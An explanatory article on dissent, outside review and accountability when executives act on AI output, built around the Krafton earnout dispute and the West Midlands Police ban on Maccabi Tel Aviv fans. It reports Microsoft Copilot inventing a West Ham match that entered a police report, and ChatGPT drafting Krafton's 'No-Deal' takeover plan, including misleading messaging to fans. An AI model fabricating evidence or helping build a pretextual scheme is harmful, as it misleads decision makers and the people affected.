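# Dissent, outside review and accountability in AI-informed executive decisions

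## What an AI-informed executive decision is and who can disagree with it

An AI-informed executive decision is one that a senior person in an organisation makes after an artificial intelligence (AI) system has supplied evidence, options, a forecast or a recommendation. Examples include a chief executive setting a budget after reading a model's sales forecast, and a hospital director acting on a briefing that an assistant drafted with a chatbot, even if the director does not know a chatbot was used. The decision owner is the person who makes the decision and answers for its results. Dissent is disagreement with what the decision owner chose. A colleague may dissent because they think the owner was wrong to follow the AI or wrong to ignore it.

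Executives have always relied on other people's analysis, and their staff have always disagreed with them, but AI changes how staff can object. An analyst who ranked five suppliers can explain and defend the ranking. A language model can also defend a ranking when asked, but its defence may have little to do with how it produced the ranking. Much of an AI system's influence also comes early, through the wording of the question or the length of the shortlist, before anyone has announced a decision to object to.

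### Where informing ends and automating begins

In a plainly automated decision, no person could have changed the result before it took effect. Decisions are harder to classify when somebody could change them but in practice never does. Regulators have had to draw this line for decisions about individuals. Draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives the legal definition. Under *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), a decision counts as automated when it has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person and is made without meaningful human involvement. Those rules protect people such as job applicants and borrowers, and would not normally cover a board's decision to buy a competitor, but the test of human involvement is still useful in the boardroom. The test, set out in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*,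 is whether a human can really influence the decision before it applies and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it.

Most of the employers whose recruitment tools the ICO examined believed their hiring decisions weren't solely automated. They told the regulator that hiring managers reviewed the scores and picked candidates themselves, but the evidence the ICO saw suggested otherwise. In the ICO's case study, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green, and the manager is trained to review every score. The manager reads the greens, looks at some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager submits them. The same manager can therefore make an AI-informed decision about one applicant while the decision about the next is automated. The ICO doesn't count designing and configuring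 the scoring as human involvement in the decision, because people did that work long before anyone applied.

The ICO's *Key findings* include an example of a company with around 10,000 applications for 100 roles. An executive choosing an acquisition target has far fewer options to consider, but some can still go unreviewed. A board that sees only the top three of forty possible targets has treated the other thirty-seven much as the manager treated the applications rated red.

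The EU's Court of Justice relied on similar reasoning in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency. A bank had refused the loan, but the court treated SCHUFA's score itself as the decision because an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The court's attention to what happened in practice suggests a rough way for any organisation to check its own process, by measuring how often the decision owner departs from the system's recommendations. A rate near zero doesn't prove that the process is automated, since the recommendations might be good, but it does mean that anyone who says a human is deciding has to show it.

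### What AI supplies at each stage, and what people can contest

The supply-chain paper *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) describes decision authority as a continuum, in which organisations can involve people more at some stages of a decision than at others. Six stages cover most executive decisions: framing the question, gathering evidence, ranking options, choosing, carrying out the choice and reviewing it. An imaginary retail chain that needs to cut costs can illustrate each stage.

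People can contest the question put to the executives, including what it leaves out. Suppose a strategy team asks an AI system to analyse a retail chain's losses, and the summary covers only which twenty shops to close. The option of renegotiating the leases has been dropped before the executives meet. In the World Economic Forum's *How AI is rewriting the decisions that leaders need to make* (2026), Alexandra Dobra-Kiel, a strategy director at a marketing group, argues that AI now matters most at this framing stage. In her view, AI makes a coherent framing almost effortless to produce, but judging it takes as much work as ever, so a competing interpretation starts to look like delay. Leaders can then test three options rigorously without ever asking whether they were the right three. Her opinion piece offers no measurements, but a company can check the point for itself by finding out who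 worded the question and when.

At the evidence stage, the system may retrieve documents, summarise them and forecast each shop's sales. Objections are mostly factual. A source may be out of date or invented by the model, or the forecast may treat a bad spring as a trend when the local manager knows that roadworks kept customers away until May. People well below executive level often have this kind of knowledge, but they can use it only if they see the evidence while it can still affect the decision.

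Ranking is less technical than it looks because someone has to choose how much each factor counts. In the recruitment tools that the ICO examined, the fit scores depended on weights the recruiter had set for traits such as adaptability. A ranking of shops also depends on weights, for profit, lease length or the number of jobs in a town with few others. The property director may accept every figure in the table and still object to the weights, or to the cut-off that puts the twentieth shop on the list and spares the twenty-first.

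Then the decision owner chooses. The system may have offered a single recommendation, or a default that takes effect unless somebody intervenes. Colleagues can contest the choice for reasons the analysis didn't cover. They may argue that it breaks a promise to the staff, carries more risk than the board agreed to bear, or isn't this executive's decision to make.

AI can also help carry out the closures by drafting and scheduling notices, and an AI agent can send them. People may then dispute whether the action matches what the owner approved and whether the facts have changed since. When the results are reviewed, a system may compare them with the forecast. People can dispute the basis for that comparison, especially the estimate of what would have happened if the shops had stayed open. If the system that recommended the closures also writes the review, a person should choose the baseline.

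The timing of an objection limits what it can achieve. While the question is still open, an objector can add an option. Once the decision owner has a ranked list of options and a deadline, the objector can do little except ask for a different option on the list or try to stop the decision altogether.

### Formal authority and real influence

Economists already have terms for this problem. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Real authority depends on who has the information. A manager who must sign off on a proposal but knows little about it has formal authority but may have almost no real authority.

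*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction to AI, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. Tony Bader, a technology company's chief operating officer, similarly argues in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) that a signature shows who was accountable for a decision but not who shaped it. He wants companies to record what the system ranked, filtered, summarised or set as the default, along with the name of the person who approved the result.

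The gap between formal and real authority can be wide. Suppose an executive approves fifty AI-ranked recommendations in a quarter but has time to examine the basis for only ten. The executive has formal authority over all fifty, but the outcome of the other forty depends on the ranking and whoever set it up, unless something looks odd enough to prompt a question. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that affect a subordinate's real authority. In *How Might AI Change the Workplace?*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 700 corporate executives, mostly in finance, and found that faster decision-making was among the largest benefits firms had seen from their AI investments. Faster decisions leave less time to examine each recommendation, so they probably widen the gap, although the survey did not test that.

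The analogy with a subordinate holds only partly. Aghion and Tirole wrote about people, whose initiative grows when they have more say, and that half of the theory has no obvious counterpart in a forecasting model. Nor does the AI necessarily hold whatever influence the executive has lost, since an analyst wrote the prompt, a vendor trained the model, and a department set the weights. Someone who wants to contest how a choice took shape will usually do better to find those people than to dispute the software's output.

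It also matters who sees the output first. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026), a paper on workplace design, raises the questions of whether AI output goes to the worker doing the task or to their supervisor, and whether the firm has any procedure for disagreements between people and AI. If the ranking of shops goes straight to head office, the local manager who knows about the roadworks won't learn of it until the closure notice arrives.

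### Three different disagreements

People who say they "disagree with the AI" may mean quite different things, and the difference affects what evidence would settle the matter.

One kind of disagreement is with the output, as when the regional director says that the forecast for a particular shop is wrong. This need not be dissent, since nobody has chosen anything yet and the decision owner may well agree. People can often resolve it by checking, for example by correcting the input, running the forecast again and comparing it with last year's sales. It becomes personal when an executive uses the output to challenge a colleague's work. Brian Elliott, who co-led a survey on AI at work for the research and media company Charter, describes a finance chief who puts the marketing chief's campaign into ChatGPT and quizzes her on the result. She then has to rebut the chatbot's output to defend weeks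 of her own work.

A person can also object to a leader's decision to adopt the output while accepting that the output is accurate. For example, closing a shop may be wrong even if the forecast is right, because of a promise, legal duty or risk that nobody put into the model. Evidence that the model performs well doesn't answer this objection. Krafton, a games company, ended up in court after its chief executive acted on a chatbot's plan, and the dispute was hardly about the accuracy of a forecast.

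People may also disagree with a leader who rejected the AI's output. Rejecting an AI recommendation in a decision that is one's own to make is an override, and anyone who disagrees with it is siding with the AI. That position is awkward to defend because the dissenter may be unable to explain why the system recommended what it did, and the best available evidence is often its record on similar decisions. Even a good record may not be enough. *From Automation to Augmentation* cites a theoretical result that a principal who wants effort from staff may resist delegating to an AI that is more accurate than the staff, because delegation weakens their incentive to invest in their own judgement. A leader can therefore have a sound reason to override a better forecaster. But a leader who merely disliked the answer can use the same reason as an excuse, and colleagues can tell the two cases apart only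 if the leader has to give reasons.

A company that only lets staff report errors in AI output, such as a faulty forecast, has given them no way to complain about the executive who makes the decision.

### How far executives rely on AI

Automation bias means relying on an automated aid instead of checking other evidence. The hiring manager who glances at the reds fits this description, though a heavy workload would produce the same behaviour. The bias includes both acting on bad advice and failing to notice a problem because the system raised no alarm. The second error is harder for a colleague to catch because there is no recommendation to argue with.

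Whether executives are especially prone to it is uncertain, but one large survey gives some cause for concern. In August 2026 Charter surveyed 5,002 US office workers who use AI at work, all at companies with at least 100 employees. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports that 32.8% of executives said they trust AI more than their own judgement, compared with 34.8% of managers and 16.3% of individual contributors, who manage nobody. *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) specifies that the question was about trust "on work decisions", and adds that executives were more than twice as likely as workers to trust AI over a knowledgeable colleague. This last finding is the most relevant to dissent, because the knowledgeable colleague is the person who would be objecting.

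The survey left out people who don't use AI, and only 503 respondents were executives, a group that included vice presidents and founders as well as chief executives. Even if those executives were a random sample, their figure would have a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, so the two-point gap between executives and managers could be due to chance. The gap between both groups and everyone else is too large for that. "Work decisions" could mean anything from a merger to the wording of an email. Peck also points out that Charter measured what executives say about their trust, not whether they follow AI advice on consequential decisions.

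More executives than workers said they always or usually fact-check AI output before using it (81% against 71%). But according to Elliott, executives were also 3.3 times as likely as workers to use output they doubted. He told Batchelder that they probably have less fear of losing their jobs over a mistake, though this explanation is a guess. If the pattern is real, checking alone won't protect an organisation, because some executives check, have doubts and go ahead anyway. A colleague with standing to object would be useful at that point.

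Executives' use of AI looks more modest when measured by time. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, and central banks helped recruit them in most of those countries. In a typical week, 28% used no AI, 41% used it for up to an hour, and only 7% used it for more than five hours. The average was about an hour and a half. CEOs used it more than other executives did in the US and the UK, the two countries with a breakdown by role. In the UK, the share of respondents who never used AI fell from 45% to 25% in less than a year, so the survey probably understates current use.

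The time an executive spends using AI is a poor measure of AI's part in a decision. An executive who has never opened a chatbot may work from slides whose figures, ranking and recommendation came from one. Neither survey measured this indirect reliance, which is the kind a decision owner is least likely to notice.

### Two ways of judging the decision owner

Process accountability means judging leaders on how they reached a decision, including what evidence they looked at, whom they consulted and whether they answered objections. This is fair to leaders because a careful decision can turn out badly through no fault of theirs. But they can also follow a process just for show, and AI makes that easier. In an afternoon with a chatbot, a leader can now produce scenario analyses and a list of considered alternatives that would once have taken a team several weeks, so the length of the file is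 no longer much evidence of how hard anybody thought.

Outcome accountability means judging the leader on what the decision led to. Good records don't excuse the leader if the closures lose more money than they save. But luck affects results, which may take years to arrive, and a leader who expects to be judged only on results can be tempted to hide bad news or choose whatever will look good by the next review. Process and outcome accountability differ most when a leader overrules a well-founded objection and the risky decision turns out well. The leader has then failed on process despite the good outcome, and the colleague who objected has to work out whether it is worth speaking up next time.

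## Two decisions that went wrong at Krafton and West Midlands Police

Organisations rarely publish internal objections, so staff deciding whether to speak up can seldom learn what became of earlier ones. Two decisions from 2025 are exceptions. The South Korean games company Krafton seized control of its own studio, largely following a plan that ChatGPT had written. West Midlands Police in England recommended a ban on visiting football fans, then supported it with a report that included a match Microsoft Copilot had invented. A court examined the first decision, and inspectors and MPs examined the second, so readers can trace who disagreed and what effect it had.

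### Krafton and the earnout

Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the American studio that makes the underwater game *Subnautica*, in October 2021. It paid $500 million up front and promised up to $250 million more as an earnout, a later payment that depended on the studio's revenue. Krafton would owe $3.12 for every dollar of revenue above $69.8 million, up to the cap. That formula gave Krafton a reason to delay new games, but the sellers had negotiated for the founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and the chief executive, Ted Gill, to keep operational control of the studio, including the timing of launches, as long as any one of them worked there. Krafton could dismiss them only for serious causes such as fraud or intentional dishonesty.

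The studio planned to release *Subnautica 2* on 14 August 2025 in early access, where players buy an unfinished game and help to improve it. Will (2026), the judge in the later lawsuit, *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*, reconstructed Krafton's reaction from internal messages and testimony. In May, Krafton's finance team forecast an earnout of $191.8 million, or $242.2 million in the best case. In its own analysis, Krafton valued the studio at about $93.5 million. Changhan Kim, Krafton's chief executive, had led the purchase and feared that paying would make him look like a "pushover". He told Cleveland that the payment could reduce the studio's book value and that he would have to answer for it, and he asked whether they needed to rush the release. Kim already faced outcome accountability, which gave him a reason to want the game delayed.

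Some people at Krafton thought the game was ready enough. The company's creative director wanted to go ahead with early access that year. Thiago Oliveira, whom Krafton had assigned to support the studio, wrote to a colleague, but not to Kim, that he was starting to think people wanted excuses not to pay.

Maria Park was Krafton's head of corporate development, sat on the studio's board and acted as its advocate inside the parent company. Around the start of June she told Kim that the game wasn't in such bad shape, and that this could become a point of dispute if the matter went to court. On 2 June she told him more bluntly on Slack that, even after dismissing the studio's leaders with cause, Krafton would very probably still owe the earnout if the game met its sales goal. She added that Krafton would gain little beyond punishing them, and might face a lawsuit and damage to its reputation.

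This warning came from Park, though press accounts have credited it to Krafton's legal department. In the court opinion, the lawyers mainly help to carry out the plan, for instance by drafting a letter of demands to the founders. They may have advised against it in private, but legal advice is usually privileged, so any objection might not appear in the opinion.

Kim then asked ChatGPT, which answered that the earnout would be "difficult to cancel", in line with his colleague's view. Kim complained to Park that Krafton could only be "dragged around" under such a contract and asked her to contact the legal department. She sent him the clause that gave the studio's leaders operational control.

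Park had put her objection in writing to the right person a month before the dismissals, and Kim's reply shows that he understood it. But she had no power to delay him, and he didn't have to explain why he was going ahead. The opinion doesn't describe anyone taking her warning past Kim to Krafton's own board.

### The "No-Deal" strategy and the dismissals

Kim kept consulting ChatGPT, and at its suggestion he set up a task force called Project X to either negotiate a deal on the earnout or take over the studio. When he asked what to do if the negotiations failed, ChatGPT produced a "Response Strategy to a 'No-Deal' Scenario". It advised Krafton to keep telling fans that it was protecting quality, to lock down the studio's publishing rights on Steam, the main online shop for PC games, and to start collecting material for a legal defence. It also covered how to replace staff who resigned and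 how to combine pressure with incentives so that moderates inside the studio would push for a compromise.

Will found that Krafton followed most of this advice over the next month. On 12 June it posted a message on the studio's websites saying that it had asked the founders to lead the game again and, falsely, that they were considering the invitation. It shut the studio out of its Steam account. Gill repeatedly asked for access back but got no official reply. On 27 June, with talks stalled, Krafton's head of strategy, Richard Yoon, suggested to Kim that it might be easier just to do a takeover, and Kim told him to set a date.

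Krafton dismissed all three leaders on 1 July. The only reason it gave was that they intended to release the game too early. It installed a new board at the studio, on which Park kept her seat, and the board barred anyone from releasing the game without a majority vote. The new chief executive, who was already running another Krafton studio, had never played an Unknown Worlds game.

Unlike Park, Gill and the founders had a contractual right to decide when to launch. Krafton could override it in practice by controlling the Steam account, and it took a lawsuit to restore the right. Fortis Advisors, which represented the studio's former shareholders, sued on 10 July. Krafton then changed its reasons, arguing that the founders had hidden their semi-retirement and that all three leaders had downloaded large amounts of company data.

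On 16 March 2026 Will rejected both arguments. Krafton had long known about the founders' smaller roles. Will found that the downloads were wrong, but that the three had made them to protect the studio's work during a takeover, without intending to deceive. Will reinstated Gill with full control of the launch, ordered Krafton to restore his access to Steam, and barred it from using the studio's board to get around the ruling. The founders did not get their jobs back, because one protected leader was enough to restore the studio's control. Will also extended the earnout deadline by 258 days, the time Gill had been out, to 15 September 2026, and left damages for a second phase.

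The parties settled before the court decided that question. *Subnautica 2 Devs Are Getting Higher Bonuses Than They Were Contractually Obligated* (Parreno, 2026) reports that they had kept fighting over the early access launch. They filed to dismiss the case on 30 June, according to NSP News. The game had been on sale since May. *Messy Subnautica 2 saga ends with Unknown Worlds CEO departing again* (Holt, 2026) reports that it had sold more than four million copies and triggered the bonus, which Krafton will pay to all the studio's staff over three years. Gill left again as part of the settlement. Park had been right about the lawsuit and right that dismissing the leaders would not get rid of the earnout.

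ChatGPT's answer about the earnout was sound, and its later plan responded to a question about how to win, so it would be a stretch to call this a case of AI error. Will ruled on what the contract allowed and why Krafton had acted, and found that the company had looked for a pretext. A consultant might have written much the same plan. ChatGPT probably made it easier for Kim to get a detailed strategy, since he didn't first have to persuade a colleague to write one, though the colleagues who carried it out don't seem to have needed much persuading.

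### What the chat logs added

Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs, including the 2 June conversation. The court still knew about the answer because he had repeated it to Park on Slack, and it had the "No-Deal" strategy because he had shared it with Yoon. Deleting an AI conversation doesn't remove the parts that somebody has already pasted into a message, and those can reach a judge like any other company record.

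Kim wrote to Park that ChatGPT "starts to answer" that the earnout was hard to cancel, which may mean that its earlier replies had been more encouraging. Nobody can check, because the log was deleted. A finished strategy document shows what a leader was advised to do, but the log would also show what he asked for, how often he asked, and which discouraging answers he set aside. That evidence would be valuable to a colleague whose warning had no effect. A company that keeps its executives' emails has the same reasons to keep their conversations with AI.

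### West Midlands Police and the away fans

On 6 November 2025 the Birmingham club Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv with no visiting supporters in the ground. It is hard to say who decided to exclude them. Birmingham City Council was responsible for the safety certificate. It took advice from a safety advisory group of council officials, police and other bodies, which relied heavily on the police. The area's elected police and crime commissioner, whose job includes holding the chief constable to account, told MPs that it was "not a decision of West Midlands Police". The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) nevertheless concluded that the force's input was the main driver. In the economists' terms, the council had formal authority and the police had most of the real authority, so anyone who objected would have had trouble finding the decision owner.

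The force had first planned to admit the away fans. It changed its position after reading official Dutch reports and holding a video call on 1 October with Dutch police, who had dealt with serious disorder when Maccabi played Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. Nobody recorded the call. The West Midlands officer who took part turned his handwritten notes into an email and then threw the notes away. The chief inspector of constabulary, who heads the body that inspects police forces, found that accounts of the conversation varied too much to establish what the Dutch had said, and that the force had not spoken to police in other countries where Maccabi had played more recently (Cooke, 2026, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*).

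British police call the officer in overall charge of an operation the gold commander. A silver commander makes the tactical plan, and bronze commanders run particular parts of it, such as intelligence. On 7 October the silver commander gave the advisory group an oral briefing, which Cooke considered broadly accurate. Two days later the group's chair wrote that there had been "challenge" to excluding away fans and asked the police for a clearer rationale. The gold commander replied on 10 October with a letter that exaggerated the Maccabi fans' part in the Amsterdam disorder. According to the Home Affairs Committee, some of the letter's claims came from an AI search. On 16 October the group advised Aston Villa to cut the visitors' ticket allocation to zero.

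The chair's question was the closest thing to a formal challenge before the decision, and it made the evidence worse because the people who answered it had already chosen their recommendation and replied with a stronger case for it. Checking the claims would have required asking someone else, and the disorder in Amsterdam was a matter of public record.

The advice drew heavy public criticism, including from the prime minister, and the group arranged to reconsider it on 24 October. The chair asked for a written report that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight" placed on it. The silver commander then wrote the report containing the match that Copilot invented. The invented match therefore played no part in the advice of 16 October, although the ban stayed in place after the second meeting. The IOPC (2026), the watchdog that investigates police conduct, has since said the 24 October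 briefing "underpinned" the decision, but that can be true only of the decision to keep the ban. Cooke did think the errors in the earlier letter would have been in the commanders' minds when they made their recommendation.

Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the written report.

| Claim in the police report | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi's last match in the UK was against West Ham on 9 November 2023 | There was no such match |
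| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers over several days | Dutch commanders put the number at 1,200; the force's own records had about 2,000 |
| More than 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli military | The force had merged several sources and presented the result as fact |
| Between 500 and 600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, not residential communities |
| They tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police knew of one flag; official reports had three incidents involving flags |
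| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | There was one report of an assault on one driver, and damage to other vehicles |
| They threw members of the public into the river | A Maccabi fan ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by a pro-Palestinian group |
| Several Dutch officers were injured | One officer had hearing loss |

Apart from the invented match, every one of these errors made the disorder or the visiting fans look worse. Cooke put this down to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. It is unclear how many of the errors came from AI. Cooke traced only the invented match to Copilot, while the committee believed that false claims about the fans' behaviour were also partly AI-generated. At least one error was human. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, later admitted that the figure of 5,000 officers was a "professional assumption".

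### Who could have objected in Birmingham

The bronze commander for intelligence had no part in preparing the written report, and some of its material never went through the force's intelligence unit, so the force didn't validate everything it used. An intelligence officer who was given the draft and asked to confirm the West Ham match would have had a good chance of finding that it never happened, and wouldn't have needed any special authority to check.

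The force consulted local Jewish residents only after it had recommended the ban. Before that, it had spoken to the Community Security Trust, a charity that works to protect British Jews. The trust's representative warned that he did not speak for the local community. He also said a ban would "not go down well" and would feel like an attack on Jewish people, whether or not they supported Maccabi. He thought that singling out a community would look insensitive after the terrorist attack on a Manchester synagogue, which took place two weeks before the advisory group's decision.

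Somebody did object before the decision. The force recorded his comments in its community impact assessment but took them no further. He disputed the choice but did not challenge the evidence about Amsterdam. The committee thought that local Jewish residents might have given the police a different view of the Maccabi fans, which the force was not hearing from the groups that opposed the match.

The advisory group could have refused the recommendation. But Cooke found that the police made their case so emphatically that members had "little or no option" but to accept it, and that an unusual number of senior officers came to the meetings. The group also included councillors who had campaigned against the match. The committee criticised the group for accepting the recommendation on thin evidence, but concluded that such groups aren't equipped to challenge the police on a question with national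 consequences. Cooke placed the main responsibility at an earlier stage, inside the force. Banning away fans was wholly exceptional, and the recommendation "should have been subject to greater challenge and consideration" there before the group saw it.

The government also had a chance to step in. On 8 October the national football policing unit told Home Office officials that a ban was the likely outcome. Ministers criticised the ban in public only after it was announced, which raised the profile of the match and added to the risks. The committee thought a private approach with an offer of extra resources might have changed the result. It asked the government to consider an escalation route for the rare cases that such groups can't handle.

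Better evidence might still have led to the same advice. The police had intelligence that some people in Birmingham were calling on others to "arm themselves" before the match. They also expected large protests and remembered the violence by Legia Warsaw fans near the same ground in 2023. The committee accepted that the risk was real. But the force told the advisory group much more about the danger from Maccabi's fans than about the danger to them, and the football policing unit identified the events in Amsterdam as the "tipping point" in a review. Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism played any part, but the committee could not rule out political pressure.

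### How the chief constable answered for it

On 1 December 2025 Guildford told the committee that the West Ham match had come from "social media scraping" and denied that anyone had used AI. On 6 January he told the committee that his force did not use AI and that the error came from a Google search. He had also told Cooke's inspectors that nobody had used AI for the report, but another interviewee told them that the match was a Copilot hallucination. On 12 January Guildford wrote to the committee to correct the record and apologise.

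The committee accepted that Guildford had not meant to mislead it. Evidence from the force suggested that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that nobody had told him at first. By 6 January, however, others in the force did know, and he had been asked directly about AI five weeks earlier. The committee called this "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity". The case shows a practical problem with holding a leader to account for AI-informed work. Guildford could not answer accurately without knowing which parts of the report came from Copilot, and the report didn't mark them.

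The commissioner might have caught the errors sooner. He had read the official Dutch account of events in Amsterdam and quoted it at length to MPs on 1 December, yet he told them in the same session that he was satisfied with Guildford's confidence in the intelligence. The committee found that he had appeared to put defending the chief constable ahead of holding him to account.

Guildford had retired by the time the committee reported in February 2026, and the committee thought he was right to retire. In August the IOPC announced that it was investigating him, a senior officer and a staff member for possible gross misconduct, and two other senior officers for possible misconduct. Guildford allegedly failed to ensure proper scrutiny of the report. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate material from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The investigation may not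 lead to disciplinary proceedings.

The inspectorate's final report, published in September, called for a government review of public safety at events and made 36 further recommendations, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). The inspectorate wants chief constables to put strong quality checks on AI-assisted intelligence work, members of advisory groups to declare when they have used AI, and a person always to verify the output. West Midlands Police has already barred AI from similar intelligence work. With a declaration, the advisory group would at least have known where to look first, though this would have helped less with the claims officers had exaggerated without using Copilot.

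### Two different failures of dissent

At Krafton, a well-placed colleague made an accurate objection in good time, but it had no effect. In Birmingham, nobody could dispute the evidence before the advisory group relied on it, although one outsider had warned about the ban itself. The two cases therefore need different remedies. Inviting more people to comment would have done little at Krafton, where Kim had already heard the argument from Park and from ChatGPT. Somebody would have needed the power to delay him, or to take the dispute to directors who had less at stake in the original purchase. That power would have been of little use to the intelligence commander in Birmingham, who had no reason to stop a report he hadn't been shown.

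Both cases are public because they ended badly, which makes the objectors look wiser than objectors generally are. When a leader overrules a mistaken warning and the decision turns out well, there is usually no lawsuit or inquiry, and nobody outside the organization hears about it. Two failures can show where an objection got lost, but not how often listening to one would improve a decision or how many good decisions a stronger right to object would slow down.

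## When disagreement makes an AI-informed decision better

Maria Park's warning at Krafton was accurate, but a company that acted on every warning would also act on the mistaken ones. An objection improves an AI-informed decision only if the objector adds something the AI output lacks, such as information the system never received or a tendency to make different mistakes. Someone must also be able to tell good objections from bad ones, or the organisation will only replace the AI's errors with the objector's.

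A shop manager who knows about nearby roadworks has information that the model lacks. An analyst who uses the same sales data and assumptions as the model will usually agree with it, even when it is wrong.

### Different information and different mistakes

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) prove in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that when the correlation between two parties' errors is above a certain level, no rule for combining their answers can beat the more accurate party working alone, however the rule weighs each side's confidence. The correlation is 0 if the parties' mistakes are unrelated and 1 if both are wrong on exactly the same cases. The paper's simple formula for the cut-off applies only when both parties are about equally accurate and not much better than chance.

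In one of their examples, two radiologists are each right on 75% of yes-or-no cases, and a referee sees only the cases on which they disagree. The referee therefore can't correct the cases that both get wrong. If the radiologists' errors have a correlation of 0.8, both are wrong on about 21% of cases and they disagree on only 7.5%, so even a perfect referee could raise their accuracy to no more than 79%. With a correlation of 0.4, both are wrong on about 14% of cases, and a perfect referee could raise accuracy to 86%.

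The proof doesn't cover discussions that produce an answer nobody started with, and executives meet partly to find such answers. In a related result, *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that the more a person's information overlaps with the AI's, the narrower the range of AI ability in which the two together outperform either alone. When the overlap is large, a weak system can leave the person worse off because they misuse its advice, and a very strong system does better without them. A company choosing someone to challenge an AI forecast may therefore gain more from a middling forecaster with separate sources than from an excellent one who uses the same data as the AI.

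### Executives forecasting Nvidia's share price

In *Research*, a Harvard Business Review article, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) compared ChatGPT with colleagues as a source of advice for nearly 300 managers and executives. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes the design. The researchers showed each participant a recent chart of Nvidia's share price and asked for a private forecast of the price one month later. They then randomly assigned some participants to discuss the question in small groups without AI, and the others to consult ChatGPT without talking to their peers. Everyone then made a second forecast.

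The ChatGPT users raised their forecasts by about $5.11 on average, and the discussion groups lowered theirs by about $2.20. At the end of the month, the ChatGPT users' second forecasts were less accurate than their first, while the groups' forecasts had improved. The ChatGPT users had also become more likely to give a price with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence, and people in the discussion groups had become less likely to do so.

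With a single stock and a one-month horizon, whichever group grew more cautious would look wiser if the price disappointed than if it soared. Having 300 participants doesn't solve this, since they all forecast the same stock. The version of ChatGPT they used also had no live market data, which a system with web search can now retrieve.

A more basic limit is that the experiment compared ChatGPT and colleagues as separate sources of advice. No group used both, so the experiment didn't test whether colleagues improve a forecast by challenging ChatGPT's answers. The researchers' recommendation to combine AI with discussion is sensible, but their experiment didn't test it.

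Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, offer a likely reason for the optimism. In 1,283 contests, they gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, twelve weeks of returns for ten unnamed stocks and asked it to rank them for the following week. Its rankings relied heavily on the latest returns, but recent winners in these data tended to fall back, so the stocks it ranked higher did worse on average. In a separate test, it forecast an average monthly return of 2.0%, while the actual average was 1.12%. The most effective change to the prompt, which had the model reflect on research into this bias, reduced it by roughly 30%.

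People who entered the same contests also expected recent trends to continue, and two other companies' models produced similar market forecasts, so a colleague or a second chatbot might not correct the model's mistake. A useful challenger to an optimistic forecast is someone with a reason to doubt the trend, such as a buyer who has just heard that a large customer is cutting its orders.

### The legal point missing from ChatGPT's list

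A colleague who has the missing information may not mention it. In *When AI Gets a Board Seat*, Stadler and Reeves (2025) describe roughly a year of executive meetings at Giesswein, an Austrian maker of wool shoes with revenue of $85 million. Starting in October 2023, they gave ChatGPT the team's agenda and questions and shared its output, sometimes during the meeting.

At one meeting, executives were preparing an announcement. ChatGPT produced a wide-ranging list of matters to deal with first, but left out the legal implications. Stadler and Reeves think the executives might normally have raised these themselves, but by then the team had come to rely on the tool to catch whatever they had missed. The two researchers call this effect the "completeness illusion". The company later found a solution.

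Fact-checking the list would not have helped, because every item on it could have been correct. Somebody had to compare it with their own idea of what an announcement involves. The list's length made that seem unnecessary, which is the less noticeable form of automation bias.

AI output also improved discussion in the same meetings. After decades together, the executives could almost finish one another's sentences, and they told the researchers that ChatGPT's clumsy interruptions made them stop and think. When they debated closing the factory that had stood at headquarters for more than 50 years, an emotional subject, ChatGPT's arguments for and against helped them discuss it more fully and factually. But this was one family firm using a model that is now old. Much of the evidence comes from interviews with the two brothers who run the firm, and there were no comparable meetings without ChatGPT.

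### People who overrule algorithms

Research on people who could overrule an algorithm is much less encouraging. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. An earlier version of the paper, covering 131 of the firms' locations, estimated that the test increased the average hire's time in the job by about 15%. Managers could hire against the test's recommendation, but among managers with similar applicants, those who appeared to do so made worse hires on average.

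*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines bail decisions. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have done, and most made overrides that were no better than random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

Some objections to an AI's recommendation come from temperament. For MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Human Factor in AI-Based Decision-Making*, researchers gave 140 senior US executives the same investment decision and told them that an AI system recommended going ahead. Depending on their decision-making style, some invested up to 18% more than others. Highly analytical executives tended to resist the recommendation because they wanted to stay in control. Everyone had the same facts about the investment, so the reluctant ones weren't drawing on inside knowledge.

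These results are a reason not to let people reverse a good algorithm on their own authority. They are weaker evidence against letting people object, since the managers and judges didn't have to persuade anybody. The algorithms also handled many similar cases, which gives a statistical tool a good chance to learn what works. An executive deciding whether to buy a particular competitor has far fewer precedents, and so does the AI system.

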